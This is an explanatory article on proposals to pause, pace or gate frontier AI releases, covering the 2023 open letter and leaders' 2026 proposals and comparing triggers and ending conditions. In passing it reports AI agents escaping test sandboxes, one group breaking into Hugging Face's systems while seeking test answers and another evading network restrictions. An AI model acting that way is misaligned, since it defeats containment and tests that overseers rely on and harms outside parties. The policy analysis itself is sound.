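# Pausing AI releases until they are shown to be safe: the case made by industry leaders and the objections to it

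## The difference between halting training, internal use and release

Since 2023, some technology executives have proposed that AI companies hold back their most capable systems, or slow work on them, until someone has shown the systems to be safe. The press tends to call all of these proposals a "pause", but they differ in what would stop. A 2023 open letter asked laboratories to stop training models above a certain level of capability. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026 by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proposed that government block or reverse the release of any model that fails safety tests. Three months later, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) asked for slower progress and added that pacing "does not mean halting model training". A company could do any one of these things without doing the other two.

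A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It is stored as a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep most of these files on servers they control and sell access to the models. The public buys subscriptions, and businesses use an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests to the model. A new model earns no revenue from customers until it is released, and customers can easily switch to a rival's better model, so even a few weeks' delay can cost the developer money. When the US government announced a voluntary review of new models in June 2026, the law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to consider whether their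 release schedules should allow for it.

### From training to withdrawal

Developers train a model on a large cluster of specialised chips, which process text, code and images for weeks or months and adjust the model's weights until it predicts that material well. Further rounds teach the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse some requests. The developer can stop a run at any time and resume it later from a saved copy of the weights. Outsiders have much less control over this stage. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, which by the California State Assembly's account would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training began and to build in a means of shutdown, but the governor vetoed it. In the European Union, developers can sign the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary way of showing that they comply with the EU's AI Act.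 Signatories commit to continuing a model's development, sale or use only if its risks are acceptable, but they make that decision themselves.

Testing overlaps with the later part of training. Company staff and invited outsiders look for dangerous abilities and try to get round the safeguards. The US government's review, which is officially voluntary, also happens at this stage. Under the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers may give federal agencies access to models with advanced cyber capabilities for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive them. The order states that it creates no power to license or veto a release, but Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*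 (2026) lists the gaps the review could leave, beginning with major developers that decline to take part. The terms of the review were still unpublished in October 2026.

Companies often use a tested model internally before they release it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available exclusively within the organisation that developed it. They distinguish this from development, when the system exists but the company is not yet using it for its work. The internal version can differ considerably from the one customers later get. Companies often run "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and an internal model may have permission to change experimental code or launch training runs. In practice only management can readily stop internal use, because outsiders seldom know of it. Internal models do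 not generate the user reports, press coverage and independent research that products on the market do. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that developers have no standard procedure for reporting on such models.

Release means making a model or product available to people outside the company that built it, whether a selected group or the whole public. As long as the weights stay on the company's servers, the company keeps control over access to the model. The research literature calls this structured access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarizes it as an arrangement in which the developer provides the model through a controlled interface and can enforce rules, monitor use and revoke access.

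Governments have the most control over AI models at release and afterwards. *Article 93* of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic take two models offline (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

### What each kind of halt leaves running

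A release halt means withholding or withdrawing a product until a stated condition is met. A training pause means not building new or more capable models, whether or not existing ones stay on sale. Pacing means slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Staged release and restricted release fall short of a halt because the model is still released, though with some caution.

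| | Training of new models | Use by the company's staff | Use by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release halt | Continues | Continues | Stops for the product in question |
| Training pause | Stops | Continues | Continues for existing models |
| Pacing | Continues, with slower gains | Continues | Continues |
| Staged release | Continues | Continues | Widens in steps, with checks between them |
| Restricted release | Continues | Continues | Selected users only |

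People most often confuse a release halt with a training pause. A company under a release halt can still train a stronger model, and can use the unreleased one to help build it. The halt protects the public from one product but does little directly to slow the field. A training pause would slow the field more directly, but every model already on sale would stay there with whatever faults it has.

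Pacing resembles a mild training pause but is harder for an outsider to check. A training pause can be verified, at least in principle, by establishing whether the company has stopped training. Judging whether a company has slowed down enough requires agreement on how to measure capability and how fast it may increase, and honest observers could disagree about both.

*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting held that year at Columbia University, describes staged release as gradually giving a broader set of actors access to a model, so that experts can examine its use at every stage. The stages can differ in who gets access or in what is released. In *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a small group of selected firms gets access before the wider public. An interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public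 Goods* (2026) instead described releasing research papers first, then an API, and finally the weights.

At any given time, a restricted release can look the same as a staged one, with access limited to a few selected users. In a staged release, the developer commits to a next step if the checks go well, whereas a restriction may last for the model's whole lifetime. In June 2026, for instance, Anthropic put a limited version of a model on general sale while keeping tight limits on access to the fuller one, according to Gulf News' *AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive*.

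Open weights are model parameters that a developer has published for download. Many people call such models open source, a term that implies more than access to the weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud-based or API, downloadable, and fully open. Open weights belong to the downloadable level. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) explains that a fully open model also comes with its source code, training data and documentation. For someone deciding whether to halt a release, the difference between downloadable and fully open matters less than the difference between API access and download, because a developer who shuts down an API ends access to the model through it, but has no way to recall copies that people have already downloaded.

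Any halt or slowdown can also be unilateral, when one company acts whatever its rivals do, or coordinated, when several companies or countries act together.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a company finishes a model and lets only its own staff use it. The company has complied with a halt on releases, but it has not paused training, and the model may be speeding up the training of its successor. Kwon and Casper quote Amodei as describing Claude in a "very active role in designing the next Claude". The halt addresses misuse by strangers but does little about loss of control or the speed of progress, and it confines the model to internal use, where outsiders can see least of what happens.

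Legislation differs in how it treats internal use. California's law on frontier models, AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so staff use does not count. It still requires the largest developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Under a federal bill that Kwon and Casper examined, enforcement would begin only when a system left the company.

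If the company offers the model to fifty chosen firms before it has been shown to be safe, that is a restricted release. It breaks a promise not to release the model until it is shown to be safe, but not a promise only to keep it from the general public. SB 53 counts it as deployment if the firms use the model for their own work, but not if they receive it mainly to evaluate it. The developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys the model, and a large developer must include a summary of its risk assessments. Fifty firms can also mean far more than fifty users, because a bank or software company may give the model to thousands of employees or build it into a product it sells.

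The withdrawn app is harder to classify. A company takes a consumer app off the market but keeps selling the underlying model to developers. An app is a system, meaning a model together with the interface, instructions, filters and tools around it. The EU code's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies to providers of models rather than systems, though signatories must consider the software that others may foreseeably build the model into. Here the company has withdrawn the product but still supplies the model. This removes the fault if it lay in the app, such as missing age checks or a feed that spread harmful output. If the fault lay in something the model itself can do, a developer with API access may be able to build a similar app within days.

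Nobody can halt a model once others have downloaded its weights. Anyone with the file, suitable hardware and ordinary software can run the model without contacting the developer again, share further copies, or retrain it to remove its refusals. Each copy works as well as the original, and the developer has no list of who holds one. The developer can take down the download page, change the licence or decline to publish the next version, but none of these steps disables copies on other people's machines. Similarly, a provider facing a recall under Article 93 could withdraw only what it still controls. The EU code's security duties reflect this limit, requiring signatories to protect a model's weights only until they publish or securely delete them.

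Open-weight models are the only kind whose release nobody can reverse, so a halt on them has to come before publication. This supports the sequence in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, where the developer first offers the model through an API, which it can correct or shut down, and publishes the weights only once it is confident that the risk is minimal. The American review covers closed models but not open-weight ones, according to 高 (2026) in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

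### Trigger, scope and ending condition

A proposal for a halt must specify what triggers it, what it stops and what ends it. The trigger may be a test result, an accident, a government order or a level of capability. Signatories of the EU code set trigger points in advance for extra checks on a model, and may define them by elapsed time, the computing power used in training or the number of users. A company will find it harder to argue away a trigger it named before it had a finished model to sell than one it chose afterwards. The halt may cover training, staff use, sales to selected firms, sales to everybody or some combination of these, and it may apply to one model or to all models above some threshold.

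The withdrawal of June 2026 affected internal use as well as release. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from using two models. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for all customers, but it kept its other models on sale. The company understood the trigger to be a reported way around one model's safeguards. The letter gave no specific details, so Anthropic had no defined fault to repair, and it was unclear what would end the restrictions. The government lifted them 18 days later, according to a company announcement quoted by Willison (2026).

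A halt can end on a set date, whether or not anyone has learned anything by then. It can also end when the model meets a standard of evidence, such as passing a safety test, provided that somebody knows how to build the test. A halt with no stated ending condition is effectively a ban, because it continues until whoever imposed it chooses to lift it. The developer cannot tell what work would bring the end nearer, so it has more reason to spend money on lobbying than on fixing the model. The phrase "until it is shown to be safe" becomes an ending condition when somebody has settled what evidence would count and who will judge it.

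## The 2023 open letter and the executives who signed or declined it

Much of the later argument about pausing AI goes back to the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter to AI laboratories. The institute is a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from new technology, and its founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The letter is dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and hundreds of others signed it publicly on 29 March, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, a notice from Mila, the Quebec institute he founded. Kahn (2023) covered it for Fortune the same day in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. By 5 May the institute had counted 27,565 signatures.

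### The terms

The signatories called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include every key developer. If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, governments "should step in and institute a moratorium". During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for advanced AI, which outside experts would audit and oversee. The protocols were meant to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also wanted AI developers and policymakers to speed up work on lasting institutions, including regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, and liability for harm that AI causes.

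The open letter called for a coordinated pause in training. The Future of Life Institute confirmed in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on 31 March, that it was not asking anyone to stop using systems already on the market. Under the pause, OpenAI could have kept selling GPT-4, connecting it to other software and releasing weaker models. That same week, a separate group, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, urged the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases. Its president, Marc Rotenberg, also signed the open letter, so the two requests were easy to confuse.

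Two of the letter's terms were loose. First, the letter did not define its threshold, "more powerful than GPT-4". The institute later suggested that the pause could apply to training runs above a set amount of computation, which it called a good proxy for a model's power.

It was also unclear when the pause would end. Six months was a minimum, and the signatories did not settle what should happen if the protocols were unfinished by then. They also did not settle how much proof the protocols would require. "Beyond a reasonable doubt" is the standard for a criminal conviction, but the footnote to that phrase cites principles from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which require that AI systems not "pose unreasonable safety risk". A system could meet the OECD's standard and still fall well short of the criminal one.

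### The executives who signed

The best-known business signatories were Elon Musk, who then ran Tesla, SpaceX and Twitter, and Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple. Emad Mostaque signed as chief executive of Stability AI, and Connor Leahy as chief executive of Conjecture, a smaller AI laboratory. The institute also listed co-founders of Pinterest and the cryptocurrency company Ripple, and the head of Getty Images, among the prominent signatories. The heads of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic did not sign, although three research scientists at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, did. The institute described the developers able to train beyond GPT-4 as "a very small pool", and most of the executives who signed were therefore asking other companies to stop.

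Leahy gave the fullest reasons. He told Fox News that the risk was "human extinction", that a small group was building systems faster than anyone could understand them, and that larger systems would be harder to control. He stressed that only a handful of companies would have to stop. He argued that people can only react to exponential growth either too early or too late, and he preferred too early.

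Musk's reasons were similar. In an April television interview quoted in Fox News' *Elon Musk to Tucker Carlson*, he called AI more dangerous than badly managed aircraft design and said it had the potential for "civilization destruction", however small the probability. Mostaque's signature seemed more surprising to the public broadcaster GBH, which noted that his company made Stable Diffusion, an image generator that competed with OpenAI's. The pause would also have left Stable Diffusion on sale.

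Other signatories did not share Leahy's and Musk's fears. The institute's staff had written the letter in consultation with Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI nonprofits, and everyone else saw it only when asked to sign. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who signed, was less worried about self-improving machines than about the wide use of "mediocre AI", including by criminals and terrorists. A training pause would have done little about that, since such systems were already on the market.

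Some of the early signatures were false. The institute admitted that people had maliciously added names after someone shared the letter on social media before its planned publication. ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development* reported that Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, denied signing and said he disagreed with the letter's premise.

### The executives who declined

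Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google, responded to the letter on the podcast Hard Fork on 31 March (Mollman, 2023, *Google CEO won’t commit to pausing A.I. development after experts warn*). The hosts asked why he could not simply email his engineers and tell them to stop. He replied that this would mean little if other companies carried on, and that "there is no way to do this effectively without getting governments involved". He thought the organisers had meant the letter to start a conversation, and he welcomed that.

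Pichai's objection was closer to the letter's position than it sounded, because the letter also called on governments to step in if the companies failed to agree. The institute had predicted his difficulty, writing that laboratory leaders would probably like a pause but might feel competitive pressure to continue. Pichai said that AI was too important not to regulate, and too important not to regulate well, but he did not ask for the moratorium.

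Andrew Ng, who runs the computer vision company Landing AI, agreed with Pichai about enforcement but drew the opposite lesson. Kahn quoted Ng as saying that only governments could make a moratorium work, and that governments that halt technologies they do not understand set "a terrible precedent". Ng also pointed to people AI was already helping in education, healthcare and food.

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, told Reuters on 3 April that he did not think "asking one particular group to pause solves the challenges", and he doubted that every country would agree to stop (Pringle, 2023, *‘It won’t solve the challenges’*). He also said he did not understand who could stop, or why they should. His phrase "one particular group" was not quite fair, since the letter covered all laboratories, but the letter contained no plan for bringing in other countries. The institute answered that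 six months was too short for anyone to catch up.

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, had the most at stake, since the letter used his company's model, GPT-4, as the limit. The letter also quoted a recent OpenAI statement that developers might "at some point" need independent review before training future systems, and added, "That point is now." Speaking by video link to an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 13 April, Altman agreed with parts of the letter and said that OpenAI had spent more than six months on safety work between finishing GPT-4's training and releasing it. But he did not consider the letter "the optimal way to address it", and he complained that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", as quoted in Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023).

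Altman also criticized the letter for leaving out other things OpenAI was building on top of GPT-4 that raised safety issues, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman*. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and critic of the letter, similarly expected harm from existing models that developers were connecting to the internet through plugins, which let a model use outside services. Marcus told the Senate in May that a few weeks after OpenAI introduced plugins, an outside developer built Auto-GPT, software that let AI systems run code and go online. All of this work could have continued during the proposed pause. A halt on releases or a limit on what models could connect to would have addressed it more directly.

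Anthropic neither signed the letter nor openly refused to. Its spokesman told Kahn that the company thought it "helpful that people are beginning to debate different approaches" to safety, and referred him to an earlier blog post.

At a Senate hearing on 16 May (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-037*), Altman proposed an alternative to the pause, government licences for the most powerful models. He preferred to set the threshold by capability, and gave the ability to help create new biological agents as an example. Marcus wanted a process like US drug approval, in which a developer makes a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use) and qualified outsiders review it. Under either scheme, a developer would have to meet a condition for each powerful model, whereas the letter would have stopped all of them for the same period.

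Two weeks later Altman signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit. The statement ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war but did not call for a pause. Altman publicly accepted that the danger was serious, so his disagreement with the March letter was about the remedy.

### What happened next

No laboratory announced a pause, and no government imposed a moratorium. For a while, OpenAI did part of what the letter asked by holding off on GPT-5, though for its own reasons. Altman said in April that the company was not training the model and would not do so "for some time", and he told the Senate in May that it had no plans to start within six months. OpenAI did not commit to continuing the delay, and outsiders could not verify Altman's account. The Decoder (2023) pointed out that it conflicted with a Morgan Stanley analysis from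 February. By June, Google DeepMind was developing a new model, Gemini.

Musk told the VivaTech conference in France on 16 June 2023 that he "didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause" but had wanted to put his view on record. Mollman (2023), in *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*, also reported further objections. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, called the proposal "not plausibly implementable". Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google that year to warn about AI, thought the research would happen in China instead.

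By then Musk was building a competitor. A Nevada filing dated 9 March 2023, almost two weeks before the date on the letter, names him as the sole director of X.AI, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI*. In April the Financial Times reported that he was discussing funding with investors and had acquired thousands of Nvidia processors. Metz and McBride (2023) reported in *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft* that he announced the company, now written xAI, on 12 July. Reid Hoffman told them that he looked "a little bit askance" at anyone who called for a pause while speeding up a project of their own. Hoffman, a co-founder of Inflection AI, was himself a rival and had sat on OpenAI's board.

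The matter came up again in 2026, when Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change from a nonprofit went to trial. OpenAI's lawyers argued that the suit was meant to help xAI, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026), and asked why he had not disclosed the new company when he signed the letter. Musk answered that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" with hundreds of other signatories. Lopatto and Robertson (2026), who covered the trial live, wrote that he signed shortly before incorporating xAI. The Nevada filing suggests that he signed afterwards, since nobody is likely to have signed a letter about GPT-4 before OpenAI released it on 14 March.

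The letter restricted only training beyond GPT-4, so Musk did not break its terms by registering a company, hiring researchers or buying processors. A person can also consistently want everyone to stop but still compete if others do not. But a pause would have given a new entrant time to hire staff and acquire equipment while its rivals paused training, and the other signatories could not weigh that interest if they did not know about it.

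### Whether a pause would have helped in 2023

The institute's question-and-answer page addressed doubts about what a six-month pause could achieve. Amodei, who was already running Anthropic in 2023, returned to the question in September 2026 and said that a pause "made little sense back then". The models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own in the world or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks, so researchers trying to make future systems safe would have had little to study. Amodei compares studying those models to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He thinks current models are worth studying and extra time would now be useful, but he still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

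The institute's "central hope" was that competing companies would stop racing and use the time to agree on how to proceed more safely. Amodei's objection does not apply to that part of the plan, because companies can agree to report large training runs or admit auditors before anyone has built a deceptive model. His objection is much stronger against the promise of protocols that would make systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt. In 2023 nobody could have tested such protocols against the behaviour they were meant to prevent, because the models did not yet show it.

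Altman's account of GPT-4 suggests that useful safety work on the models of the time could fill six months. OpenAI did this work after training the model and before selling it, so the account is better evidence for delaying a release than for pausing training.

Six months was probably too short to set up the institutions the letter called for. The organisers conceded that their governance proposals would "undoubtedly take longer", and hoped that a pause would build the political will for them. The EU's code of practice and California's law on frontier models both arrived in 2025 without a pause, and neither goes as far as the outside audits the signatories wanted. A six-month pause from March 2023 would have ended about two years before either, unless it had made governments move faster.

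People who now agree that AI is moving too fast still disagree about Leahy's argument for acting too early. Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician who signed the 2023 letter, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he responds to Amodei's plan to slow down with "You need to stop the car!"

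## What AI company leaders proposed in 2026 and on what conditions

In 2023 neither Dario Amodei nor Sam Altman signed the open letter. By the end of September 2026 both had called on the whole industry to slow down, and Altman's company had twice stopped training its newest models. Their proposals changed during the year. In June, Amodei was mainly concerned with which models a company may release. After an unreleased model took part in a break-in in July, most proposals dealt with how fast companies build models and how they use them internally.

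### June: a power to block releases

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models with cars, aircraft and medicines, which the economy needs but which can kill many people if badly designed. He wants a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. A qualified outsider would have to test every model above a set threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the government judged from the results that a model posed an unacceptable risk, it could block or reverse the release.

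The government could use this power only for the four named risks, so it could not hold back a model because of its effect on jobs. Amodei also asks for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The tester could be a public agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects.

A failed test would trigger the block, and the developer would end it by meeting the standard. Amodei describes that standard only as "high", and much depends on who defines it.

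Like any release halt, the block would not restrict internal use, so it would do little about the fourth risk, automated research. Amodei accepted that governments might need harsher measures if AI came to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than aircraft, but he thought it was too early to design those measures.

On 4 June, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). It disclosed at the same time that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code. Co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research institute, made the proposal. Anthropic said it was not demanding a pause, according to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic’s Jack Clark and Marina Favaro push a global AI pause*.

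### July: the employees' statement

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The models had been taking a cybersecurity test and were looking for the answers. One was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), so a rule about releases would not have covered it.

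A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list that day and counted 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The number later reached 1,324, according to Willison. Amodei signed, as did Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, and Anca Dragan, head of AI safety at Google DeepMind.

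The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" that a slowdown would need. They did not ask any company to slow down yet, so the statement set no conditions for starting or ending a slowdown. In the text thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they argued that society "may need the option to buy time", while competition discourages each company and country from acting alone.

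The request was modest enough to attract people who wanted different things. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, did want the race to slow, and compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Nate Soares, who has long advocated stopping, called the text decent by the standards of 2024 but far from candid, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026).

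OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language. It was therefore less of a staff revolt than the list of names suggested.

### September: from release to pace

Pachocki went further in early September. He wrote that no laboratory had solved monitoring or alignment (making a model pursue what its developers intend) well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). He called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory rules. That same weekend, OpenAI published an account of how it was using AI to speed up its own research (Kahn, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, 2026).

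On 9 September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, asked Congress for mandatory national rules on testing, independent assessment, cybersecurity and incident reporting in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). According to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, the request included evaluations that a model would have to pass before deployment, which brings it close to Amodei's position in June.

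Lehane also promised that OpenAI would "slow or stop the development or deployment" of any system it could not sufficiently safeguard if going ahead would pose an unacceptable risk. The promise covers training as well as release, and OpenAI can keep it without waiting for others to act. But OpenAI itself decides when a risk is unacceptable and when the safeguards are good enough.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* three days later. In January he had considered it fundamentally impossible to slow or stop AI, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back (Puel, 2026, *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*). He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was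 the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar group of AI agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access to its models and staff, much as an employee would have. Anthropic committed to this step whatever its rivals did.
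2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need government support, partly because of competition law.
3. Democratic governments seek similar arrangements with authoritarian ones.

The slowdown itself comes in the second and third steps. Embedded evaluators can report whether a company keeps its promises, but they do not oblige it to slow down. Puel reasonably called the unilateral measures modest, but he was wrong to call them the first from any laboratory, since OpenAI had already paused some of its training that summer. Amodei considers a company to have gone slowly enough when it has taken "adequate time" to align and safeguard its models and outside evaluators have confirmed this.

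Other executives responded within hours. Altman committed OpenAI to embedded evaluators, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", according to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026). Musk had signed the 2023 letter. His statement made no commitment on behalf of his company SpaceX, which now has a large AI business.

Altman and Amodei both say that pacing does not mean stopping, but they describe it differently. Altman expected progress to be "slower than it otherwise could be" because safety cases and monitoring have significant costs (quoted in ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, 2026). In his version, a company does the safety work and accepts whatever delay results. Amodei's second step would limit the rate of progress directly. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, was closer to Altman. She argued that pacing should give a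 laboratory enough time to meet a safety bar, which need not be a fixed delay (The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*).

Altman set a stricter condition at the UN Security Council on 23 September, arguing that a company should train a model only if it has a strong case that people will keep control of it. He considered no level of catastrophic risk acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1% (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*).

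Two days later, OpenAI stopped training its latest models after an agent got round the network restrictions of its test environment on 20 September and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI also stopped evaluating the models and running them with outside tools, but kept ChatGPT and the API on sale, according to the Chinese newspaper report *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (北京商报, 2026). The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", as Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. Here again, OpenAI would decide for itself when it had met the condition.

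### November: speed limits and thresholds

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined five principles for American legislation. Three would require developers to assess risks, undergo tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The other two are a speed limit, meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The speed limit, which was the newest idea, would govern how AI may build the next AI, and Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

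In this essay, Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. "If we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", he added. This reverses the burden of proof in his June proposal, which required a model to pass a test before its developer could sell it. Under his November position, Anthropic would continue to develop models unless it came to believe that nobody could make them safe.

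Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on 30 November. It starts from the view that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI", but sets out two principles for limiting it, quoted in Downes (2026). There should be "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) becomes relative to people, and progress past each threshold of capability "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place".

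The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and basing the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do. They did not say what the threshold should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, as Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

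Downes, a Canadian writer on learning technology, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. The second principle would impose a limit, because it would stop a company that reached a threshold without adequate safeguards. But nobody has fixed a threshold yet, so his description is accurate for now.

### What each proposal would stop

| Proposal | What would stop | Trigger | What would end it | Who must take part |
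|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, June | Release of the model in question | Outside tests show unacceptable risk in one of four areas | Meeting the safety standard | Developers above a computing threshold, by law |
| Employees' statement, July | Nothing yet | None | None | The US government and other countries |
| Lehane for OpenAI, September | Development or release of a system OpenAI cannot safeguard | A risk OpenAI judges unacceptable | Sufficient safeguards | OpenAI alone |
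| Amodei, September, with Musk's agreement | Nothing outright; capabilities would grow more slowly | Already met, by faster self-improvement and the Hugging Face attack | Evaluators confirm that companies took adequate time | Anthropic alone for evaluators; other companies and governments for the slowdown |
| Altman at the UN, September | Training of a model | No strong case that people will keep control | Such a case | Every developer |
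| Amodei, November | Full recursive self-improvement | Reaching the speed limit | None; it is a standing rule | Frontier developers, by law |
| Altman and Brockman, November | Progress past a capability threshold | Reaching the threshold | Demonstrating sufficient safeguards | All frontier laboratories |

In June, Amodei asked for a model's release to be halted if it failed its tests. OpenAI supported something similar in September when it asked Congress for evaluations before deployment. In the autumn, Amodei and Altman called mainly for slower development, and Musk agreed with them. Altman's UN speech and the 30 November proposal go further, because they would stop training of a particular model, or progress beyond a particular point, until a developer had shown that its safeguards were adequate. None of these leaders asked for an immediate training pause with a minimum length in months,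 which the 2023 letter had demanded.

The proposals also differ in who decides whether the conditions have been met. Amodei relied on outside testers and the government in June, and on embedded evaluators in September. Lehane's promise leaves the decision to OpenAI, and Altman and Brockman didn't say who would make it. A condition such as "sufficient safeguards" is much weaker when the company that wants to proceed decides whether its own safeguards are sufficient.

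Other large companies were less supportive. Meta's chief scientist signed the July statement, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposed a coordinated slowdown. Microsoft was more concerned with protecting open-source AI. In July, it and the chipmaker Nvidia led an open letter urging the Trump administration to do so, according to The AI Daily Brief. OpenAI joined after a short delay. Anthropic did not sign, and instead asked for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

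Lehane argued that a developer can support both open weights and pacing if open models stay well behind the frontier, and wrote that most of them compete on cost, control and speed of response. He also warned that open models would increasingly approach today's frontier. Once they do, a rule that requires pre-release tests for closed models but exempts open ones would not cover the only models that nobody can withdraw after release.

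Most of these proposals depend on government, and the US government was reluctant. President Trump told reporters in September that the country was not going to be "putting on brakes", Condon reported.

### Objections about motive

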